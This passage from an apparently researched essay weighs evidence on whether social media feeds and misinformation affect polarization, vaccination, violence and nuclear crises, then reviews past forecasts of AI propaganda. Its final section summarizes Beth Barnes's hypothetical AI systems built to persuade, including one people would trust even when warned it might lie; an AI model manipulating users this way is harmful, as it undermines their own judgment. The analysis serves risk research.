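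The simulation has only 600 users and 600 videos. Its users' tastes never change, so it leaves out the effect Russell feared, in which a system makes people want more extreme material. But it shows that a bot's path through YouTube is poor evidence of what happens to human users.

### Two experiments on X

The view that feeds are harmless is harder to defend for X. Its users see much more politics than Facebook's do, and academics have found ways to experiment there without the company's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds as they loaded. *Science* published the study in November 2025.

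The extension treated a political post as polarizing if a language model found that it had at least four of eight features, such as hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. About a tenth of the posts in participants' normal feeds met this test. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with normal feeds for the first three days and altered feeds for the next seven. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 took part in a trial that pushed polarizing posts far down the feed, and 529 in a trial that added more of them. Each trial had its own control group.

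Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer polarizing posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. According to the researchers, Americans' feelings toward the other party had taken about three years to cool by 2.1 degrees. While scrolling, participants who saw fewer polarizing posts also felt less angry, by about five points out of 100, and those who saw more felt angrier by about the same amount. The final survey detected no such difference in anger.

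The estimates are imprecise, and the effect of removing the posts could be anywhere from almost nothing to four degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the change would last. All participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and saw at least some politics there. Still, two separate trials moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which makes a chance result less likely. The longer experiment by Stray and colleagues also reduced hostility slightly.

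Piccardi and colleagues showed that polarizing political posts increase hostility, but they did not show that X's algorithm does. They suspected that it does, because political posts get more engagement than others. However, they also found that polarizing posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, so ranking by engagement would not obviously favor polarizing posts over moderate ones.

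Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's real algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers paid people to use one or the other for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 participants had been using the ranked feed beforehand. The researchers could therefore run two experiments, one on people who switched the algorithm on and another on people who switched it off.

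| Outcome, in percentage points | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans emphasize | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the four changes in the first column are statistically significant. The algorithm showed people somewhat more conservative content, over a quarter more posts from political activists, and 58 percent fewer from news organizations. It had no effect on affective polarization or party loyalty in either direction. So it seems to have moved some people's opinions to the right without making them dislike the other side more.

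The first column depends on only 1,206 people, and the ranges around its figures are wide. The shift of 5.5 points could be as small as 0.8 or as large as 10.2. The effect came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. These results concern one platform under one owner, and a different algorithm could favor the left or neither side.

### Why switching off may not undo switching on

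If the algorithm's effect were fully reversible, the second column of the table would contain negative numbers about as large as the positive ones in the first. Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference mainly by the accounts that people follow:

1. A user on the chronological feed sees only posts from accounts she has chosen.
2. She switches to the ranked feed, which adds posts from strangers, including conservative activists.
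3. She likes some of them and follows their accounts.
4. If she later switches back, those accounts are still on her list, and their posts keep coming.

To check this, the researchers reconstructed what people's chronological feeds would have contained after the experiment. Those who had switched the algorithm on would have seen 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those who had not.

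This matters for the Meta experiments because Guess and colleagues mostly tested one direction, taking people off a ranked feed they had used for years. If Facebook's ranking had already influenced whom they followed and what they believed, switching it off might change nothing. A null result would then be compatible with a substantial past effect, though it would not be evidence for one.

The explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently to the same posts than people who kept the default. The size of the asymmetry is also uncertain. On the question about Trump, switching on added 5.5 points and switching off removed 1.0, a gap of 4.5 points. The margin of error on that gap is about 5.4 points, based on a rough calculation from the published figures, so the gap could be due to chance. The gap for policy priorities is clearer,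 at 5.6 points with a margin of error of about 4.5.

### From users to voters

An effect on a platform's users has to be diluted before it describes a country. Here is a rough conversion of the largest result on US politics in the table, the one about the investigations of Trump. It rests on four assumptions:

- 23 percent of voters use X, which is the share of Americans that Nyhan and colleagues give for Twitter.
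- 76 percent of those use the ranked feed, as in the experiment.
- The feed affects all of them as much as it affected the people who switched it on.
- It has no effect on anyone else.

The change among all voters is then 0.23 × 0.76 × 5.5, or about one percentage point. Using the low and high ends of the estimate gives a range of 0.1 to 1.8 points. The third assumption is generous, because the experiment admitted only fairly active users. The fourth may be too strict, since people repeat what they read to friends who have never opened the app.

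People who change an opinion also don't necessarily change their vote. If one in ten of the people whose opinion changed also switched from one candidate to the other, that would be about 0.1 percent of voters. The gap between the candidates would move by 0.2 points, since each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. In 2016, Clinton needed to win all three of the closest states that Trump carried, and she lost one of them, Wisconsin, by almost 0.8 points. To reverse that result, four in ten of the people whose opinion changed would have had to switch candidates. That seems unlikely, given that the experiment found no change in party loyalty, but a shift of 0.2 points could decide a closer election.

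### What experiments on individuals miss

All these experiments compare two groups of people living in the same country at the same time. Both groups share the same politicians, newspapers and friends, so the comparison cannot detect any changes social media might make to them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ranked feeds reward insults, so politicians insult each other more. This makes everyone 3 degrees colder toward the other party, whether or not they use social media. People who read ranked feeds become another degree colder because of what they see there. An experiment that takes some of them off the ranked feed will find a difference of 1 degree, although the full effect on users is 4. A larger sample would make the 1-degree estimate more precise but would still miss the other 3 degrees.

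There is some evidence that politicians respond in this way. In 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported from leaked documents that European political parties had complained to Facebook about its 2018 ranking change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 percent. This is one party's account of its own behavior, and parties have a reason to blame others for their attacks. But experiments on users would not detect this kind of effect.

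The experiments have the same problem on a smaller scale. As Iyer notes, people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. The algorithm had helped choose what those friends read and shared, so the experiments removed only part of its influence. None of these studies could show what would happen if a whole network changed its ranking at once and the people posting on it adjusted to what the new ranking rewarded.

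Comparisons between countries can capture these wider effects, but they are much worse at identifying causes. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured affective polarization in 12 wealthy democracies over four decades. It rose fastest in the United States, rose more slowly in five other countries, and fell in six. All 12 adopted the internet and then social media. If feeds had a large effect on every society that used them, hostility should have risen in more than half of these countries. Feeds could still increase hostility in a country already dividing for other reasons, as Harris suggested to Wiblin.

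### Small groups and whole democracies

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argued that the public debate has been wrong about how much false and extreme content people see, how far algorithms are responsible for it, and whether it causes wider problems such as polarization. They read the research as showing that most people see very little such content, and that those who see a lot of it have usually sought it out.

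Budak and colleagues thought that big numbers had misled people. The Internet Research Agency's posts, for example, may have reached 126 million people, but they made up about 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds. On Twitter, one percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian influence accounts. They therefore wanted platforms held accountable for what small groups like this one see. They added that harms may be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where companies moderate less and researchers have little data.

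Two of the five authors, Nyhan and Emily Thorson, had also helped lead the Meta experiment on like-minded sources, so they were partly summarizing evidence they had helped produce. Better data have since supported the summary's point about concentration. According to UTS, 23 percent of US Facebook accounts received nearly 80 percent of all the content from untrustworthy sources in 2020. For the most exposed 2.5 percent of accounts, such sources supplied about 60 percent of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

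Facebook has 231 million adult accounts in the country, and 2.5 percent of them is almost 6 million. If bad sources made a false belief 10 percentage points more common among those users and affected nobody else, the share of all users who hold it would rise by only a quarter of a point, which none of these experiments could detect. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues looked at heavily exposed users separately and found no effect, but their estimates were less precise because the group was smaller.

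Surveys suggest that ordinary social media use has little effect on people's grasp of facts. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two groups of Americans, one through the 2020 election and the other through six months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Software recorded most participants' use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, and the researchers regularly asked them whether widely shared claims were true. People who used these sites more were no worse at telling true claims from false ones. But participants had to volunteer for the tracking, and the study was not an experiment. Time spent on a site is also a crude measure, since it does not distinguish people who follow epidemiologists from people who follow unreliable sources.

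In 2023 Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues published a much larger systematic review, covering 496 articles on digital media and democracy, and reached a more negative conclusion. They found that digital media tended to be associated with more political participation and better access to information, most often in autocracies and new democracies. The links with falling trust, growing populism and rising polarization were more pronounced in established democracies.

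The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Budak and colleagues asked whether exposure to false and extreme posts changes ordinary people's minds. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues covered digital media from broadband to Twitter, and most of the articles they reviewed reported correlations, which could arise because angry people spend more time online. Counting the studies that point in one direction also doesn't show how large the effect is.

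Some studies in this wider literature identify causes, and these are the best reason to take the second review seriously. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, who later worked on the X experiment, compared regions of 116 countries as fast mobile internet arrived between 2008 and 2017. Approval of governments fell where coverage grew, and in Europe populist parties gained votes. Because they compared whole regions, their results include any effect on local politicians and newspapers. The internet also helped people learn about real corruption, so part of the lost trust was probably deserved. The study measured internet access in general, so it could not separate the effects of feed ranking from those of everything else online.

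### How large an effect the evidence allows

Changing an ordinary American user's feed for a few weeks or months seems to shift their feelings toward the other party by zero to about two degrees on a 100-degree scale. It can shift particular opinions by perhaps five percentage points on a highly political platform, and by much less on Facebook. Across the electorate, the effect on such an opinion would be around one point. That could matter in a very close election, but it is nowhere near the public losing touch with reality, and it gives little support to Russell's claim that feeds had helped bring back fascism.

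The evidence on slower and wider effects is much weaker. Years of use might have several times the effect of seven weeks, and politicians who learned to write for the algorithm might have affected people who never used the feed. Nobody has measured either effect well. The differences between countries suggest that feeds are not the main cause of polarization, but not that their contribution is negligible.

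Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's causal chain from feeds to catastrophe begins with ranking making people more hostile. The experiments suggest that ranking does this, but only slightly, at least in the short run. Anyone who still considers feeds a major risk factor therefore has to argue from their gradual effects on whole societies or their effects on a small minority of users.

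## Does a poor information environment make catastrophes more likely?

Even if social media has damaged public knowledge more than the experiments could detect, the charge of neglect also depends on whether a misinformed public leads to worse handling of pandemics, mass violence and war. Researchers have the most evidence on pandemics, because they could study so many decisions made during COVID-19. They have only close calls and imagined scenarios to study for nuclear war.

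### Vaccine misinformation and deaths

In September 2020, before regulators in Britain or the United States had approved a COVID-19 vaccine, Sahil Loomba, Heidi Larson and colleagues ran a randomized trial in both countries. In each country, 3,000 people saw false claims then circulating on social media and 1,000 saw accurate information. At the start, 54.1 percent of the British participants and 42.5 percent of the Americans said they would definitely accept a vaccine. The false claims lowered those figures by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States. Dunning described the trial for Imperial College London in *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*.

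At the time, scientists thought at least 55 percent of people would have to accept a vaccine to stop the disease from spreading, so a six-point drop seemed as if it might determine whether enough people did. But by the end of 2021, about nine in ten Britons over the age of 12 had received a first dose, including many who would not have said in 2020 that they would "definitely" get vaccinated. New variants also infected vaccinated people, so no level of uptake ended transmission. Larson had warned that the trial could not reproduce a real social media platform.

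In three other experiments, reported in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022), a single true or false item about vaccination had no significant effect on willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, judged the average effect of misinformation on intentions to be small. There is even less evidence of an effect on behavior. A systematic review, *The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, counted 29 studies that linked misinformation to reluctance about vaccines, but only four that linked it to lower uptake.

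A small effect per person can add up if enough people see the material. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) tried to estimate the total effect in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. In experiments with 18,725 people, they measured how much different items changed the intention to get vaccinated. They used those results, ratings from volunteers and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links about vaccines, then accounted for how many Facebook users had seen each one.

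Falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged did more harm per view than unflagged material that encouraged doubt about vaccines, but few people saw the flagged falsehoods. The unflagged material had 46 times the total impact, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. Much of it came from mainstream news organizations, as MIT Sloan (2024) noted. One *Chicago Tribune* story reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination. It reached more than 50 million Facebook users and got over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota.

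The story was accurate, but it misled people because they could learn almost nothing about risk from one death without knowing how many people had been vaccinated safely. Deleting every flagged falsehood on Facebook would have prevented only about a fiftieth of the damage that Allen and colleagues estimated. Their result therefore supports the worry about ranking by engagement more than the worry about lies, though newspaper editors, rather than Facebook, had chosen the headlines.

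In an exploratory calculation, the researchers estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the skeptical material. To turn that into deaths, one has to make several assumptions:

1. The change in intention that participants reported straight after reading lasted until they could get a vaccine.
2. People acted on their intentions at a known rate. The researchers did not observe whether the participants got vaccinated.
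3. The people who stayed unvaccinated faced a typical risk of dying.

KFF, a health policy research group, estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 US deaths between June 2021 and March 2022. If about 60 million adults were unvaccinated at any given time, roughly one preventable death occurred for every 250 of them. At that rate, three million people put off vaccination by Facebook would account for about 12,000 deaths, or 1 percent of the more than one million Americans who have died of COVID-19. The true number could easily be a tenth of that if those people were mostly young or got vaccinated a few months later. It could also be higher, since the calculation leaves out masks and everything people saw outside Facebook.

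A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found that countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, while standard scores for pandemic preparedness predicted very little. This is the best evidence for Seger's general claim that a society's response depends on more than its laboratories. But trust is not the same as accurate information, and trusting countries differ from distrustful ones in many ways that a statistical model may miss.

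Bad information can kill people on an enormous scale if it persuades even one person with enough power, so its average effect on the public would be a poor measure of the danger. Around 2000, President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa doubted that HIV causes AIDS, and his government delayed giving patients antiretroviral drugs. *A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media* (Alatawi, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that 333,000 people died as a result. Mbeki reportedly found some of his ideas about AIDS on the internet, years before social media platforms began ranking feeds.

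### Facebook and the killings in Myanmar

The most serious accusation against a social media company concerns Facebook's role in Myanmar. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, the army began killing Rohingya civilians and burning their villages. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate and called for senior generals to be prosecuted for genocide. Most internet users in Myanmar relied on Facebook for nearly everything they did online, and it was full of posts calling the Rohingya vermin or invaders.

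In March 2018, the mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role". The mission's full report that September was more careful. It called Facebook a useful instrument for spreading hate and the company's response slow and ineffective, but said the extent to which posts had led to violence still needed an independent and thorough examination. Facebook conceded in November that it had not done enough to stop people from using its service to incite violence.

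Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concluded that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had substantially contributed to the atrocities against them. Amnesty used leaked company documents and interviews with refugees to make a strong case that Facebook had ignored warnings and that its ranking rewarded hateful posts. But it could not measure how many attacks would have happened without that ranking.

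The army probably did not need Facebook to attack. It had driven out some 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, and mobs killed Rohingya in 2012, when roughly 1% of people in Myanmar were online. The army also ran a covert propaganda operation on Facebook, with hundreds of staff. It is more plausible that Facebook made civilians more willing to join or approve of the campaign than that it caused the campaign.

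Researchers have measured similar effects elsewhere. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott studied a radio station that urged Rwandans to kill Tutsis in 1994. Hills blocked its signal in some villages, more or less by chance, so he could compare villages with and without reception. He attributed about a tenth of the participation in the genocide to the broadcasts. In Germany, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that attacks on refugees rose with anti-refugee posts on Facebook, mostly in towns where many people used it, and that the link weakened during internet and Facebook outages. If Facebook's effect in Myanmar was similar to the radio station's in Rwanda, the company shares responsibility for a terrible crime, but the crime would still have happened on a vast scale without it.

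### False information in a nuclear crisis

Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that a corrupted information ecosystem multiplies the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change. He added that online information warfare had become "an existential threat in its own right", because it could end in a worldwide dystopia without logic, truth or reality. He reasoned, according to GZERO Media's *The Fake News Atom Bomb*, that people who regularly take in falsehoods lose confidence in their institutions, including the ones that would warn them of danger.

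Lin's second claim uses "existential" more loosely than Bostrom did. In testimony to Congress, he described a threat to "American civilization and democracy" from endless political extremism (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Congressional testimony*, 2021). That would be dreadful, but Lin gave no reason to think it would be permanent. The claim about multiplying other dangers is easier to defend.

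Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020), in *Retweets to Midnight*, explained how it might happen by moving the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 into the age of social media. President Kennedy had six days to deliberate in private before he told the public about the Soviet missiles. In their version:

1. Amateur analysts find the missiles in commercial satellite images, and the pictures alarm millions of people before the president has a plan.
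2. Foreign agents and trolls spread doubts and false details.
3. Officials who want an invasion leak the plan for one through anonymous accounts.
4. Kennedy, under pressure from the public and his generals, can no longer choose a blockade or decide which of the Soviet leader's letters to answer.

They admitted that the inference from psychological research to public opinion was "suggestive, but not dispositive". Their scenario also leaves out a danger of secrecy in 1962. US officials did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. A leak about these weapons could have made the generals more cautious.

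Experiments have tested parts of this argument. *Public Opinion and Crisis Behavior in a Nuclearized South Asia* describes a survey of 1,823 people in Pakistani Punjab, who favored escalation after a provocation, so a leader can face public pressure to go to war. In *Cheap Tweets?*, Harris and Lin-Greenberg (2024) asked foreign policy experts in three countries and members of the US public to judge threats from foreign leaders. Respondents generally found tweeted threats as credible as those in press releases.

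Citizens may react differently to their own leader. In 2022, researchers had 1,687 Pakistani social media users read about a fictional Indian missile attack and then a message from their prime minister. On a scale from −1 to +1, a belligerent press release raised support for retaliation by 0.08 and a belligerent tweet by 0.22. The tweets also used more emotional language, so either the wording or the medium could explain the difference. None of these experiments tested false information.

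At least one false story has provoked a nuclear threat. In December 2016, a website published a made-up story in which a former Israeli defense minister threatened to destroy Pakistan. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Asif, believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defense ministry replied on Twitter that the story was false, and the matter ended there. The two countries were not in a crisis at the time. The same mistake between India and Pakistan during a battle would have been much more dangerous.

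Such a battle took place in May 2025, when India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone attacks for four days. South Asian Voices (2025) described a flood of misinformation and propaganda during the fighting. Indian television channels, for example, reported an attack on the port of Karachi that never happened. In *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*, Khan (2025) helped present a report that blamed mainstream newsrooms as well as platforms. According to *Pal* (Hindi, 2025), the social media researcher Joyojeet Pal said the falsehoods could have pushed the two countries closer to war. The fighting stopped on May 10, and nobody has shown that either government acted on the falsehoods.

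Governments also lie without using social media. In October 2022, Russia alleged that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. In *Introduction*, Drollette (2026) summarized analyst Polina Sinovets's argument that President Putin wanted an excuse to use a nuclear weapon and so deter attacks on the 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops retreating from Kherson. Drollette thought the episode made Lin's newer scenarios, in which AI fabrications contribute to a nuclear crisis, more believable. But Russia's defense minister made the allegation by telephone to his Western counterparts, who rejected it. The case is good evidence that states use disinformation in nuclear crises, but not that social media makes it effective.

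### Warnings that officials missed or suppressed

Open networks also carry true warnings. On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private online chat about patients with what looked like SARS. The police reprimanded him for spreading rumors, but screenshots of his message had already reached PTT, a Taiwanese discussion board, where a health official saw them early on December 31. Taiwan began inspecting passengers from Wuhan that day. It recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020, in a population of more than 23 million.

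Taiwan had other advantages, including strict border controls and its experience with SARS in 2003, so the post does not account for the whole result. But Li's message shows a risk of having platforms remove false claims during a crisis. He first wrote that the disease was SARS, which was wrong, so a strict fact-checker could have flagged one of the most useful warnings of the pandemic.

In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent an alert to phones across the state warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke (2020), in *What Can Be Done to Minimize the Effects*, cite the alert as an example of confusion that an enemy could exploit. But a member of Congress and the agency itself announced on Twitter within about 13 minutes that there was no missile, while the official correction took 38 minutes to reach people's phones. The governor was slower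 to respond on Twitter, partly because he did not know his password.

Even in a confrontation between nuclear powers, social media users sometimes call for restraint. The National Interest's *Dangerous Political Agendas in India and Pakistan are Being Promoted Via Twitter* (2020) reports that #SayNoToWar trended during the 2019 clash between India and Pakistan, as users in both countries condemned warmongering. Experts at the Stanley Foundation's October 2017 conference on nuclear crises and social media also considered that technology might empower people who calm a crisis, according to the foundation's *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2019). An estimate of the harm from open networks therefore has to subtract these benefits.

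### How much could it add to existential risk?

Invented numbers can illustrate the scale of the effect. Suppose the chance of a severe crisis in the next decade is 10 percent, and the response fails 20 percent of the time in a healthy information environment and 25 percent of the time in a poor one. The chance of a crisis with a failed response then rises from 2 percent (0.10 × 0.20) in the healthy environment to 2.5 percent (0.10 × 0.25) in the poor one.

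| Chance of a severe crisis | Failure rate, healthy environment | Failure rate, poor environment | Added chance of a failed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 20% | 25% | 1.0 points |
| 2% | 20% | 25% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 20% | 40% | 2.0 points |
| 10% | 20% | 21% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 20% | 18% | −0.2 points |

The result is the chance of a crisis multiplied by the gap between the two failure rates, so doubling either one doubles the result. In the last row, the benefits of open networks outweigh the harm. The table is based on the assumption that bad information does not start crises, which Lin would dispute. If bad information also raised the chance of a crisis from 10 to 11 percent, the result in the first row would rise to 0.75 points.

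Half a percentage point is a lot of risk if failure means millions of deaths. Comparing it with the dangers that existential-risk researchers chose to study requires knowing how often a failed response would end in existential catastrophe. The table below spreads Ord's estimates for the century evenly over ten decades and divides the per-decade figures by 0.5 percent.

| Direct risk | Ord's estimate for the century | Rough chance per decade | Share of the extra failures that would have to be existential |
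|---|---|---|---|
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 2% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.33% | 67% |
| Advanced AI | 1 in 10 | 1% | 200%, which is impossible |

Governments have failed in many severe crises, including the 1918 influenza and two world wars, and humanity has recovered from all of them. If one failure in a thousand were existential, the poor information environment would add a 1 in 200,000 chance of existential catastrophe per decade, half of Ord's estimate for natural risks. The share would need to be one in 50 to match his estimate for nuclear war. Counting only crises that might plausibly end civilization, such as the release of an engineered virus, would raise the share, but such crises occur in far fewer than one decade in ten, so the estimated frequency of crises would have to fall.

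Feeds are also only one part of the information environment. If they caused a fifth of the deterioration, they would contribute 0.1 points in the central case, and one in ten of those failures would have to be existential to match nuclear war. These numbers do not support ranking the information environment with AI or engineered pandemics unless bad information greatly worsens the response to those two dangers in particular.

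### Evidence that would settle the link

A platform could randomly reduce how much vaccine-skeptical material some consenting users saw, then check their vaccination records. If about 70 percent of people would get vaccinated anyway, the experiment would need roughly 33,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. Facebook could easily run an experiment that large. An experiment that counted deaths would need millions of participants, so researchers would still have to estimate how the change in vaccination affects deaths from what they know about the disease.

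Before the next pandemic, researchers could also measure how well people in different countries recognize reliable advice and publish their predictions. If the better-informed countries then did no better than others with similar wealth, health care and levels of trust, that would seriously weaken Seger's argument. Platforms could also release records of which posts their systems promoted in each district, and researchers studying mass violence could compare these with the dates and places of attacks, using outages as Müller and Schwarz did.

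Nuclear crises are too rare for statistical analysis, but researchers could run war games in which serving officials face the same crisis with and without a flood of false reports. Historians could also search government archives for decisions that leaders based on something false they had seen online. The records of the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan would be a good place to start, but neither government is likely to open them for decades.

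## Forecasts of AI propaganda and persuasion against what happened

Existential-risk researchers took up social media feeds only after the 2016 votes had made them notorious, but they were among the first to take up AI propaganda. In February 2017, three months after Trump's election, researchers from Oxford and Cambridge met experts on hacking, drones and terrorism at an Oxford workshop on the misuse of AI. They published their conclusions a year later, nearly five years before the release of ChatGPT. A few others were just as early, including Matt Chessen, a US diplomat who warned about automated propaganda in 2017. The remaining question is whether the field's forecasts were accurate.

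### Fake leaders and swing districts

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. That gives their forecasts a deadline of about February 2023. They described several kinds of political attack:

- highly realistic fake videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks
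- automated disinformation written for individual voters in swing districts
- software that picks out influential people, whom somebody then bribes or deceives
- floods of false or distracting posts that bury real information
- the rigging of ranked feeds to steer users toward or away from something

They also thought that easy forgery would help guilty people deny real recordings, and that synthetic media might become a large part of what people see. They expected protecting people from manipulation to be much harder than protecting computers from hacking.

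Most of these forecasts are scenarios without probabilities, so a critic can rarely prove one wrong. Brundage and colleagues also excluded unintended harm, so they covered feeds that someone had rigged but not feeds that divided a country by accident.

The best-known fake of a national leader before the deadline was a video that hackers put on a Ukrainian news site in March 2022. It appeared to show President Zelensky telling his troops to surrender, but it was crude, and few people seem to have believed it. Convincing fakes became common a year or two later.

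The forecast about denial came true more clearly. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a crowd at Detroit's airport. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who called a true scandal fake regained some support among people who had read about it, but not among those who had watched a video of it. The experiments took place before convincing fake videos were common, so calling a real video fake may work better now.

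### GPT-2 and the first false alarm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would withhold the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with faked or abusive posts, and produce spam.

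OpenAI was not an existential-risk institute, but Brundage had moved there from Oxford, and he, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei helped write both the 2018 report and the GPT-2 announcement. The two warnings therefore carry less weight than two independent ones would.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps, from a model with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in February 2019 to the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what the company learned over that period. Staff watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by May. The staff found no direct misuse in public forums, though they could not observe what governments were doing. They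 concluded that unskilled troublemakers were a less immediate threat than they had thought.

The delay probably prevented little, since students had already published a similar model. A better explanation is that GPT-2 was awkward to use. According to MIT Technology Review, researchers at Cornell found that readers believed its news articles nearly as often as those of *The New York Times*. But Solaiman and colleagues noted that getting consistently convincing text took a lot of human supervision. They expected somebody to build an easy public tool eventually and called this a substantial threat. They could not say when that would happen, and ChatGPT came out three years later.

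### Persuasion tools and a divided internet

The field's most detailed forecasts came from Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale. His *Persuasion Tools* (2020) listed six kinds of tool, including software that tests which messages work, chatbots that argue, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. He expected the tools to improve slowly and defenses to improve too, so that societies' ability to reason would decline somewhat but not collapse. He still called this a risk factor for existential catastrophe, and gave a 5 percent chance that it mattered more than AI alignment.

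He argued that small improvements could matter a great deal, for instance if a tool helped an ideology's ideas spread 10 percent faster. Suppose two ideas start with equally many believers, and one gains 10 percent on the other in each round of sharing. After 10 rounds it has 2.6 times as many believers, and after 25 rounds nearly 11 times as many (1.1²⁵). This assumes that neither idea runs out of potential believers, but political ideas usually do so early.

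In August 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of the near future. In the story, by 2024 Russia and others use language models to produce far more propaganda, and fake accounts run by AI promote much of the political content on sites such as Twitter and Reddit. Campaigns train models to write whatever moves opinion in polls. Harris wins the 2024 US presidential election. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, ruled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Each has its own censorship and propaganda, and most people rarely leave theirs.

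Much of the rest of Kokotajlo's story proved accurate, including models that work through a problem at length before answering and useful AI assistants by 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* counted the propaganda prediction among his few errors. Its writer, Scott Alexander, had worked with Kokotajlo on a later forecast, so he was a friendly judge. Kokotajlo was harder on himself when he went through the essay with Collier (2026) for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, saying he had "basically missed" on propaganda. He also said he had "huge error bars", because the real effect could be negligible or as large as he had feared.

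The tools arrived roughly when he predicted, but no visible propaganda crisis followed, so he was probably wrong about how people would use them or respond to them. He suggested that one mistake was assuming technology companies, which seemed willing to steer political debate in 2021, would go on to do so with AI. Several did the reverse. Elon Musk loosened moderation after buying Twitter in 2022, and Meta ended its US fact-checking program in 2025. Truth Social and Bluesky did attract opposite political camps, but without needing AI to do so.

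### Barnes's three machines

Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing group METR, published *Risks from AI persuasion* in December 2021. She doubted that existing propaganda worked well, because political advertising had small effects and evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in a brief encounter with a stranger. Friends and partners probably influence each other much more, but they have limited time. An AI could talk to everyone for hours a day, so it might have a large effect without being any more persuasive than a charming human.

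She described three systems and estimated the chance that each would become feasible, with about $100 million of work, at least a year before AI could make strategic plans over several months:

- 15 percent for a system so convincing that half of people would trust it over other sources for days, even after a warning that it might lie
- 30 percent for a companion to which half of people would become attached, and which would influence their opinions about as much as a charismatic partner does
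- 30 percent for an assistant that half of people would rather consult than their friends, and would allow to filter their news

She thought developers could easily train such systems. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for five million hours of participants' time, or 30 million ten-minute conversations, each followed by the participant reporting what they now believe. The weakness of training on these reports is that people may say they agree without changing how they act.

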